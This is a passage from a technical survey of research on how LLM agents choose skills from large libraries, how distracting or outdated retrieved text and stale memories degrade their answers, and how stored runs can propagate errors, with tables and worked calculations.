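The models Li tested had to name a skill, but an agent working on a task can ignore its library. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SKILL-USE*, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks. In one experiment, they installed the right skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either alone or with 9, 19 or 29 random others.

Agents mostly opened the right skill when it was the only one. Most of the drop in performance occurred by the time there were 10 skills, especially for weaker models, with little change between 10 and 30. In nearly all failures, the agent opened no skill. It opened a wrong one in at most a few percent of runs, usually one with a broad description, such as test-driven development or software architecture.

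In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Han and colleagues also tried putting a skill's full text into the agent's initial instructions, so that it did not have to decide whether to open the skill. The models that had seldom opened skills now used them much more. Among runs where an agent used the skill under both arrangements, it followed the instructions about equally well. The main difficulty was therefore recognizing from a short description that the skill was relevant.

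The harness also affects how often a model opens the right skill. In the main benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32 percent of runs in Claude Code and 65 percent in Codex.

Pushing agents to open more skills could cause other problems. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but did not call for its procedure, the models that used skills best elsewhere tended to be the worst at avoiding them. An agent that opens an unnecessary skill also reads irrelevant text that can distract it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same task without a library. When the agent followed the skill poorly, it completed less of the task than it did without the library. Some of those runs may have gone wrong for other reasons, so poor use of the skill may not explain the whole difference.

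### Searching up to 50,000 skills

A list of 50,000 skill descriptions would be too long for most context windows, so in *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave models commands to list, search and read skills. The models then named the skills a task needed, or said that none applied, without carrying out the task. The researchers scored the choices with F1, which penalizes both omissions and unnecessary choices. It is 1 for exactly the right set and 0 if the model found none of the needed skills.

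The researchers added unneeded skills to find the points at which selection degraded and collapsed. They counted selection as degraded when F1 was at least 0.10 lower than with no extra skills and did not recover in larger libraries. They counted it as collapsed when the model found none of the needed skills for 80 percent of tasks.

| Model | Extra skills at degradation | Extra skills at collapse |
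|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 26 | about 6,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 45 | about 35,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 55 | none up to 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 195 | none up to 50,000 |

An agent can avoid collapse and still perform poorly. With 50,000 extra skills, GPT-5.5 found none of the needed skills for 60 percent of tasks, and Opus 4.7 for 40 percent. The failure rates are all multiples of 10 percent, so each library size may have been tested on as few as ten tasks, and the exact breaking points deserve little weight. The large gap between degradation and collapse is more convincing because it appears in every row.

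The kind of extra skill mattered as much as the number. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.84 with 50 unrelated extra skills, but 0.59 with 50 very similar ones. Opus 4.7 fell from 0.87 to 0.71, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 0.70 to 0.46. The result supports Li's finding on similar competitors, using real skills and much newer models.

Zhu and colleagues also gave agents the skills each task needed plus just five extra ones, three of them similar to the needed skills. Success fell for six of seven models and stayed the same for the other, compared with having only the needed skills. Kimi K2.6 dropped from 66 to 54 percent and Opus 4.7 from 88 to 80 percent. Each figure rests on 50 tasks, so the size of any one drop is uncertain.

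### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model had to do | Extra skills | Largest library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Name one skill from a full list | Artificial, often near-duplicates | 200 |
| Han and colleagues | Do a task, opening skills if it chose to | Real, chosen at random | 30 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Search and read skills, then name those needed | Real | Over 50,000 |

The breaking points in these studies are not comparable. Li's is the library size at which accuracy falls to half, a much larger loss than the one at Zhu and colleagues' degradation point. Li's models also had to choose from one-line descriptions, whereas Zhu and colleagues' models could read a skill in full before deciding. Because Li's models had to name a skill, they could fail only by naming the wrong one, so Li's design could not detect the failure that Han and colleagues found most often.

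In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) give the best evidence that choosing a skill and using it during a task are different problems. They took 82 SkillsBench tasks, kept the skills each task needed, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Their three models opened 73.6 percent of the needed skills when there were no others, about 53 percent with 100 extra skills, and 27.4 percent with 1,000. The share of runs in which the models opened no skill rose from 9.3 to 51.6 percent.

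When the same models only had to select skills, they found 73.9 percent of the needed ones, even with 1,000 extra skills. So a model can often recognize the right skill when asked about it and still fail to open it while reading files and planning commands. The steady decline up to 1,000 extra skills suggests that the levelling-off Han and colleagues saw between 10 and 30 skills may not last in larger libraries.

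Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of the extra text's meaning separately from that of its length, which Li had not done. On ten tasks with 1,000 extra skills, agents opened 18.6 percent of the skills they needed. When they replaced the extra skills' names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length, the figure rose to 63.9 percent. Replacing only the descriptions raised it almost as much. A long list does little harm if its entries are meaningless. But the placeholders also left the needed skills as the only readable ones, which makes the choice far easier than in any real library, so the experiment may overstate how much of the harm comes from meaning.

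Success rates can hide much of this loss. The share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three runs fell only from 51.6 to 38.6 percent, because agents often solved them without the needed skill. On a smaller set of tasks, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3 to 30.9 percent when 1,000 extra skills were added, but its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent.

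A practical remedy is to have a model select up to five skills in a separate step and then show the working agent only those. With 1,000 extra skills in the library, this raised the success rate of one model, GLM-5, from 42.7 to 58.5 percent. Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting the task helped less.

### Libraries that agents build themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which skills to add. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let agents build their own libraries. Each agent worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. After every task, it received feedback and could write a new skill or revise an existing one.

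GPT-5.3-Codex ended with 205 skills across the five fields and reused them fairly often. GPT-4o ended with 384, including 97 in mathematics after 100 tasks, and seldom used them. One of GPT-4o's finance skills did little more than filter trading records by date, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a skill for checking that a figure taken from a financial report matches the measure, period and units in the question.

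Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's failure to combine related experience into general procedures. That is plausible, but the comparison does not show that GPT-4o's large library caused its low reuse. GPT-4o's skills were also worse. A language model graded them 5.7 on average, against 7.9, and some of the low scores came from formatting errors that would keep a skill from loading. An agent might ignore such skills in a small library too. Testing for interference would require giving GPT-4o a smaller selection of its own skills and seeing whether it used them more.

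It is also unclear how much the libraries helped. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three of the fields, the average score was 0.469 when the agent started afresh on each task, 0.585 when it kept its earlier work and feedback, and 0.582 when it could also write skills to a library. The library tended to help with answers that had to match exactly and to hurt on open-ended ones.

Merging is an obvious remedy for a library full of narrow skills, and Li recommends it for near-duplicates. It is straightforward when two skills do the same thing, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total". But if skills for sums and averages are merged, the agent still has to choose between the two operations after opening the combined skill. Having the full instructions should make that choice easier, but the agent also has more text to read. Deciding automatically which skills to merge or retire is a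 separate problem.

### Hierarchical routing

An agent can also choose a skill in stages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines hierarchical retrieval as narrowing the search at a higher level before making finer choices. For example, an agent might first choose "spreadsheets" from 20 subjects and then choose one of the six skills filed there.

Li had models choose a group of skills and then a skill within it, using libraries of up to 120 skills in groups of three. With 60 or more skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to between 83 and 85 percent. GPT-4o improved only from about 63 to 72 percent, which put it below the smaller model. Li suggests that stronger models need the help less, but that does not explain why GPT-4o ended up lower.

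The test also makes choosing from a single list look more harmful than it would be in practice. The skills in each group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only one counted as correct. An agent that chose one of the others would probably still have added up the numbers. For a library like this, merging the near-synonyms would be simpler than routing. The groups were also designed to be distinct, whereas many real skills could belong in several groups.

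When an agent chooses a skill in stages, a wrong first choice rules out the right skill. If each of two choices is right 92 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, both are right only 85 percent of the time. *OptiSkill* (2026) reports such errors in a hierarchical library for turning practical problems into mathematical optimization models. The system assigned 8.3 percent of problems to the wrong type, and 60 percent of those ended in an incorrect formulation. That is about 5 percent of all problems, although some may have been hard enough to fail anyway.

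The same limit applies when a similarity search first produces a shortlist. As *The Router Within* (2026) points out, a second stage that only reorders the shortlist cannot recover a skill missing from it. According to *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), the agent then usually tries to write the missing procedure from scratch and fails the task's tests.

A longer shortlist reduces this risk but makes the second choice harder. When a task has several parts, a single query may match only one of them, so searching with several queries can help. In Liu and colleagues' largest library, with 10,000 extra skills, a shortlist of 100 from a single query contained every needed skill for 78 percent of tasks. Having a model write several queries and pooling the results raised this to 86 percent. In the other 14 percent of tasks, the agent would lack at least one skill it needed even if it made the second choice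 perfectly.

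## Distraction by retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an agent retrieves documents or memories and usually gives the model several passages at once. The model then has to work out which of them answers the question.

Stored text can make an agent's answer worse in three ways. Distractors can push the right passage out of the retrieved set. If the right passage is retrieved, the model can still base its answer on a distractor retrieved with it. A long context can also lower the model's accuracy even when it has found the right passage.

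### How the answer drops out of the top five

Suppose a company's assistant retrieves the five passages most similar to each question, and an employee asks for the door code of the north warehouse. At first the store holds only one passage about codes, which is the right one. The company then adds near-misses, such as the codes of other warehouses and the north warehouse's alarm code. Say each near-miss has an independent 10 percent chance of scoring higher than the right passage. The right passage stays in the top five if at most four of them do, so with *n* near-misses its chance is

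P = Σ<sub>*i* = 0…4</sub> C(*n*, *i*) × 0.1<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.9<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* near-misses from *n*.

| Near-misses stored | Right passage in top five | Right passage in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 43% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 45% |

Retrieving ten passages delays the loss but also gives the model nine passages besides the answer. In practice the decline is more gradual, because some questions have closer near-misses than others. If there were 100 near-misses, and the chance were 10 percent for half the questions and 1 percent for the rest, the assistant would still retrieve the right passage for about half of them.

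Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, measured the effect on documents from Wyoming's transportation department. They kept 32 questions and the 16 documents that answered them while adding other documents at random until the store held 1,128. The system retrieved ten passages per question. The share of answer documents it found fell from 100 to 75 percent, and the share of retrieved passages that came from those documents fell from 83 to 28 percent.

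One remedy is to search only the most relevant category of documents. In the department's own system, this raised the share of passages from the right category from 77 to 85 percent but did not improve the answers. As in hierarchical routing, choosing the wrong category rules out the right answer. On a collection from nine public sources, searching only one category cut the share of correct answers from 78.2 to 56.4 percent. Searching the most likely categories together with the whole store raised it to 82.7 percent.

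Better retrieval models slow the decline. *FormBench* (2026) tested ten of them on formulation patents, and all ten got worse as the number of distracting passages grew from about 23,000 to 749,000. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, a large OpenAI model fell from 0.497 to 0.235, while a model trained to tell similar patent passages apart fell from 0.746 to 0.512.

The loss can carry over to the answers. In *M-RAG* (2026), a standard system scored 0.131 on questions about stories when it searched only the right document and 0.072 when it searched the full collection. The questions, the answering model and the amount of text retrieved stayed the same.

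Some search methods improve as the store grows. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports that keyword search improved on every measure when the collection grew tenfold, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is. Vector similarity search got worse, and the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one model that relied on it, fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent.

The evidence on agents that search repeatedly is also mixed. An earlier study of one such system, RISE, found no decline as its document collection grew. But in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), the accuracy of a version of RISE fell from 77 to 69 percent when the collection grew from 100,000 to a million documents. The added documents were long, which may have produced more accidental keyword matches.

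Most of these experiments add documents that do not answer the test questions, so they do not measure the main benefit of a larger store, which is that the assistant can answer more questions. The passages that make the north warehouse's code harder to find are the ones the assistant needs to answer questions about the other warehouses.

### When a model believes a distractor

Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant text can distract language models. To measure how distracting a particular passage is, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question with a passage that did not answer it. They told the model to answer from the passage or say that it could not. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

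DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(the model declines to answer, given *q* and *p*).

One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". A distractor passage written for the test said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A small model, Falcon-3-3B, answered with that film, even though its context also included a passage naming the correct one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

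Amiraz and colleagues tested seven models with the answer passage alone and with one distractor added. Distractors with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and those with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 6 to 12 points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent with these stronger distractors.

These passages were unusually misleading. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it, without selecting them for how much they misled a model. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.0 percent of questions correctly with two such passages beside the right one, and 92.6 percent with six. The datasets differ, but the results suggest that ordinary distractors do little harm to a large model, while especially misleading ones can still harm its performance.

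A better search can return more distracting passages, because irrelevant passages that rank highly also tend to mislead the model that reads them. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. Reranking also moves right answers up, so this doesn't make it harmful overall.

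Training can make models more resistant to distracting passages. After Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard distractors, its accuracy rose from 12.8 to 32.0 percent on questions where no passage held the answer and it had to rely on what it had learned in its original training. Where a passage did hold the answer, its accuracy was 59.8 percent, slightly below the 62.4 percent it reached after training on ordinary search results.

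### Why random documents seemed to help

In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents to the context could make answers more accurate, by as much as 35 percent in some settings. If this held generally, the mere presence of irrelevant text would improve answers.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result and traced much of it to how the test collected answers. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, or a code meaning "no answer", and the software cut off every reply at 15 tokens. When the models received only the document with the answer, they often gave the code anyway, hit the token limit or produced malformed text. These failures became rarer as the context grew longer, so accuracy rose.

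Llama 3 was the most extreme case, scoring 14.6 percent with the answer document alone and 68.7 percent with 12 random documents added. In most of its failures, it wrote a placeholder, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and dropped the restrictive instructions. Llama 3 scored 87.0 percent with the answer document alone and 85.1 percent with 14 random documents added. The other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. With a different instruction, one of the five models gained about two points from the random documents, so a small benefit may remain in some settings.

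Even in the original set-up, placing a single distractor before the answer document cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5 to 42.8 percent.

### Length without distraction

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested contexts much longer than fourteen random 100-word passages. Chroma, which makes a database for retrieval, hid one sentence in texts of different lengths and asked 18 models about it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was worded less like the question.

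In one test, the hidden sentence gave the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The distractors gave a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and their effect grew with the length of the text. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could not find an answer, whereas GPT models often confidently gave a wrong one. The test used only one hidden sentence per topic, so it gives little idea of how large the effect usually is.

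A model can fail Chroma's test by not finding the sentence or by finding it and using it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the context, the question at the end and filler in between. They separately checked whether the model could recite the facts and the question word for word.

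Du and colleagues added filler to multiple-choice exam questions until they were 30,000 tokens long. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 out of 1,000 questions exactly, but its accuracy was 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. In that last test, only the distance between the facts and the question had changed, so distraction cannot explain the drop.

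Commercial models gave less consistent results. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on the exam questions. Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics and lost 3.9 on the exam. Claude 3.5 lost 6.0 points on the mathematics and 67.6 on the exam. Because the very large drop occurred on only one task, it may be due more to the strange format than to a general loss of reasoning. All these models are old by 2026 standards, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

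Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model copies out the relevant evidence and then answers from the copy in a new, short prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on a long-context benchmark by up to 4 percent.

### Old values of the same fact

An earlier value of the fact being asked about can be a particularly strong distractor. If a patient's log gives a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, all three entries match a question about the current reading. When earlier learning makes it harder to remember something newer, psychologists call it proactive interference.

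In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave language models a list of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", in mixed order, and asked for the last value of each. Each category had between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 values to 20 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. With low and moderate numbers of values, most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category.

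More values also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun kept the list the same and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when it reported two categories, but right less than 5 percent of the time when it reported 46. Length cannot explain that drop, but the number of old values per category had not changed either, so part of the difficulty may come from reporting 46 categories at once.

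Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped, and many errors then came from values just before the instruction. This may be because standard attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, cannot selectively exclude old entries (*Learning to Forget*, 2026). Wang and Sun had more success when they inserted a made-up exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave them, and a new task began. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values as it had with 30 to 45 before. The inserted exchange weakens the influence of everything before it, so it is unsuitable when the agent still needs some of the earlier text.

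Newer models do not always resist interference better. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a similar test of 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with three values per category to 3 percent with 300. Model size made no significant difference, although Wang and Sun had found in a smaller sample that larger models resisted interference better. The weakness is not inevitable in current models, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 22 on a scale that combines all the levels and has a maximum of about 188.

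These tests are more like reading a long log than querying a memory store that returns five passages. Five passages usually contain only a few old values, and the average model handled three values per category well.

### Dates and versions

A memory can accurately summarize its source and still go out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) calls a memory stale when the current record withdraws what the memory states. Checking the memory against its original source will not reveal that it is stale, because that source still supports it.

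In realistic text, a single outdated passage can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues built questions from facts that had changed between versions of Wikipedia. They gave each model three dated passages and told it to prefer the most recent information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Current passage and two irrelevant ones | Current passage, outdated one and irrelevant one |
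|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 | 54.5 |

Neither dates alone nor sorting by date solved the problem. When the models received only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90 percent of the time with the newer one first and 75 percent with the older one first. The order had the opposite effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, which was right 42 percent of the time with the newer passage first and 70 percent with it last.

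Giving recent documents a higher search score can also push current information out of the results. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, it cut the chance that the top five results included an outdated document from 88 to 50 percent, but it also cut the chance that they included a current one from 87 to 70 percent. A fact can stay true for years, and an old document may be the only one that states it.

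*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compares reordering outdated statements with removing them. The benchmark uses facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A question about the cyclist's current team names the rider but not the team, so the old and new statements match it about equally well. Similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53 percent of the questions.

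Sorting the top two results by date put the current statement first for 92.5 percent of the questions. But the old one usually stayed in the context, and one of the two models Murshed tested answered worse from the sorted results than from the unsorted ones. In another comparison, two systems always returned the same statement first, so checking only the top result would not distinguish them, but only one had removed the old versions. When the statements carried no dates, removing the old versions raised the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 points.

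*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) likewise reports that removing replaced facts reduced answers based on old values to about zero. However, a system can do this only if it recognizes that two statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's test, a system that matched full names exactly put the current statement first for 97.2 percent of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9 percent. Matching by similar spelling against a list of full names raised it to 71.4 percent.

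An agent often has to infer that a fact has changed. For example, if a user mentions unpacking in a new city, an assistant should stop recommending the gym near the old flat. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 such implicit conflicts. The models sometimes recognized that a memory was outdated but still failed to act on the new information, and questions that assumed the old fact easily misled them.

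Replacing a fact also leaves behind any conclusions the agent drew from the old version. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect on 462 questions asked after a correction. Accuracy was 90.7 percent when the agent's memory held the corrected fact and an old conclusion, and 99.6 percent when the old conclusion was removed. Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length gave 99.1 percent, so the harm came from the old conclusion's content, not the extra text.

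## Mistaken lessons that shape later experience

When an agent stores its own runs, it can repeat a mistake from an earlier run and so add apparent evidence for that mistake to its memory. The agent retrieves the record of a similar task, acts much as it did before, and stores the result, which it may retrieve next time.

An agent can store its runs, the lessons that the model draws from them, or both. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use "error reproduction" for a loop in which a mistaken lesson shapes a run and the model then draws the same mistaken lesson from that run.

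### Following one wrong rule

Suppose an agent files an expense claim in euros without a receipt, and the finance system rejects it. The agent then attaches the receipt, converts the amount to dollars, and succeeds. It concludes that claims must be in dollars and stores this as a rule, although only the receipt mattered. This mistake is easy to make because a run usually comes with one label, success or failure, which doesn't show which action caused the outcome, as *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

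The next month, the agent follows the rule and converts another claim, which also succeeds because most offices accept either currency. After several such runs, the model stores a second rule recommending a conversion, because the successful claims started with one. Eventually the agent converts a claim for the Paris office, which accepts only euros, and the claim fails.

Whether deleting the first rule stops the error depends on when it happens.

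| When the first rule goes | What remains | How the error can return |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent uses it | The original run | The model misreads that run again |
| After the agent has used it | Runs with needless conversions | The agent copies those runs, or the model draws a new rule from them |
| After the model has stored the second rule | Those runs and the second rule | The agent follows the second rule |

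Removing the error completely also means dealing with the second rule and the affected runs. That requires a log of which rules the agent had in its context during each run. Deleting the runs would also remove any correct information they contain about filing claims.

The loop can also correct itself. A model that compares the failure in Paris with the earlier successes may work out what went wrong. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of moves while searching a simulated house for an apple and a potato. After the agent found such objects in later runs, the explanation stored in its memory for the early failures was that searching had used too many moves.

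### Experience-following

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied the simpler loop in which an agent stores only its past runs. They tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies network attacks from features of the traffic. For each task, EHRAgent retrieved four past runs, AgentDriver retrieved one, and CIC-IoT Agent retrieved three.

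They measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved tasks, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. For EHRAgent, task similarity was the highest cosine similarity between the new question and any retrieved question. Output similarity was a plagiarism detector's score for the new code against the code from the best-matching record. For AgentDriver, they scored the similarity of two paths *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> as exp(−|*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>|²), which is 1 for identical paths and close to 0 for very different ones.

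As the memories grew, the agents found closer matches, and their outputs became more like the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property and also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone probably overstates how much the agents copy, since similar tasks often have similar right answers.

A second experiment, on AgentDriver, gives stronger evidence. Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the stored paths had been causing errors in the new ones. They call this error propagation. When the agent stored every run, the gap between the two versions widened over time. Adding random errors to the initial memory also made performance drop quickly within 500 tasks, even when the agent stored nothing new.

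A simple calculation shows how copying can make a memory worse than none. Suppose an agent working alone fails 30 percent of the time. With a memory, it copies a stored run on 80 percent of tasks and works alone on the rest. Copying a mistaken run always fails, and copying a correct one fails 5 percent of the time because the tasks differ slightly. If a share *e* of the stored runs are mistaken, the agent's failure rate is

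0.8 × (*e* + 0.05 × (1 − *e*)) + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10 + 0.76*e*.

With only correct runs in memory, the agent fails 10 percent of the time. If it stores every run, the share of mistaken runs in memory, *e*, drifts towards the failure rate, and both settle at 0.10/0.24, or about 42 percent. A checker that keeps out half of the mistaken runs and none of the correct ones would hold the failure rate at about 17 percent.

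### Adding everything or adding selectively

Xiong and colleagues started each agent with 100 or 180 example runs and compared four rules for adding more. One rule added nothing, and another added every run. A third added runs that a language model judged successful (for EHRAgent, runs that the agent itself signalled it had finished). The strictest rule added only runs whose output matched the right answer. The table gives the success rate in percent, with the final number of stored runs in brackets.

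| Runs added | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| All | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Those that matched the right answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

The first two agents performed worse with everything added than with nothing added. For CIC-IoT Agent, the first three results are too close to tell apart with 1,200 test tasks. The strict rule worked best for all three agents, but it stands in for a human checker who is never wrong, which agents in real use seldom have.

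The EHRAgent result is surprising because most of the approved runs must have been wrong. The agent answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly but added 1,781 approved runs, so at least a thousand of those were wrong. Yet its success rate was more than twice as high as when it added every run. Some wrong runs must therefore do far more harm than others, and runs that the agent never finished may be among the more harmful ones. The calculation above doesn't account for this because it treats all mistakes alike.

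### Three ways to delete runs

Xiong and colleagues then tested three deletion policies. Periodic deletion removes runs that the agent has hardly retrieved lately: for EHRAgent, those it had not retrieved at all in the last 200 tasks. History-based deletion waits until the agent has retrieved a run about five times, then removes it if the tasks that used it went badly on average. The combined policy applies both. (The paper's formula for it deletes a run only if it fails both tests, but the policy usually left fewer runs than either test alone, so failing one was evidently enough.)

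The same checker selected the runs to add and scored the later tasks. The table again gives success rates, with the number of stored runs in brackets.

| Checker | Deletion | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Right answers | Periodic | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Right answers | History-based | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
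| Right answers | Combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Language model | None | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Language model | Periodic | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Language model | History-based | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Language model | Combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

Periodic deletion removed 60 to 85 percent of the stored runs and never lowered success by more than 1.5 points, so most of those runs contributed little. History-based deletion raised success for all three agents when the checker had access to the right answers. When the checker was a language model, history-based deletion lowered CIC-IoT Agent's success by 7.6 points, presumably because the model misjudged results and deleted useful runs.

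The strict checker had already kept mistaken runs out, so removing mistakes does not explain why deletion still helped. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to misaligned experience replay, in which a stored task resembles the new one but its solution gives little guidance. History-based deletion removed runs whose tasks were about as similar to new tasks as those of the other runs, but whose solutions resembled the agent's outputs much less. In the expense example, the agent might keep retrieving a correct hotel-bill run for mileage claims, which need a different form.

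### Keeping the runs and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues compared storing runs with storing lessons in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They used the models Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. Each agent updated its memory while working through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks.

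Their own design, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent chooses one of four ways to use similar runs. It can read them directly, or have the model extract action patterns from successes, work out a plan from successes, or write warnings based on failures. In an example Wang and colleagues constructed, the agent has to heat an egg, and three related attempts have failed. The model writes three warnings, including one against heating an object before picking it up. The agent uses this guidance once and then discards it.

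To choose among the four, the agent looks up to ten similar past tasks and scores each method by

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of tasks it looked up and *n* is how many of them used that method. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the method needed an extra call to the model. The second term favours methods the agent has seldom tried. For example, if warnings succeeded on both of the two tasks that used them, their score is 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. Plans that succeeded on two of four tasks score 0.45 + 0.38 = 0.83. (The average also gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks.)

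The table gives success rates after ten rounds, averaged over three repetitions. Reflexion and ExpeL are earlier methods. Reflexion stores the model's written reflections on its attempts, and ExpeL keeps a list of general rules.

| Model and setting | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | Runs | Lessons | Runs and lessons | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
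| Llama, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
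| Gemma, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine rows. With Gemma, Reflexion was slightly ahead on ALFWorld, and storing both runs and lessons was ahead on ScienceWorld. Both leads are smaller than the variation between repetitions. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls per task on average, partly because the agent sometimes read the old runs without having the model write guidance.

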